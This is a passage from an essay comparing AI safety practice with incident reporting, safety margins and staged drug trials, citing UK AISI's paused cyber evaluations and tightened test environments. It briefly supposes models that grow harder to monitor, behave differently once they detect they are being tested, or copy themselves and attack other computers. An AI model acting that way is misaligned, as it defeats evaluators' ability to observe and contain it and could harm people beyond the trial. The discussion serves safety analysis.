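Incident reporting carries over best, because it needs no theory of how the system works. UK AISI reported its July incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its testing. But people can only report failures they notice, and noticing them gets harder if models become harder to monitor.

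Safety margins are easier to apply to an AI system's surroundings than to its behaviour. A boiler inspector can apply extra pressure, but nobody has a scale on which one prompt is one and a half times as dangerous as another. Developers can still keep a model's access well below the level it could misuse. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An early warning threshold for capabilities is also a margin, but it helps only if developers act when a model reaches it.

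Medicine's method of staged trials works in part for machine learning. A developer can give a new model to a few testers, then to a few thousand users, and watch a single agent before running a thousand copies. Drug trials work because volunteers' bodies react much as later patients' bodies do, and because a bad reaction in one volunteer doesn't spread to everyone else. But a model that detects that the early stages are tests may behave differently after release, and harm from a model able to copy itself or attack other computers could spread beyond the trial.

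The other fields also had time to build a record on something that stayed the same. Aspirin is still the molecule that went on sale in 1899, so its record covers more than a century of use. But Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and by November the company had released Mythos 5.2.
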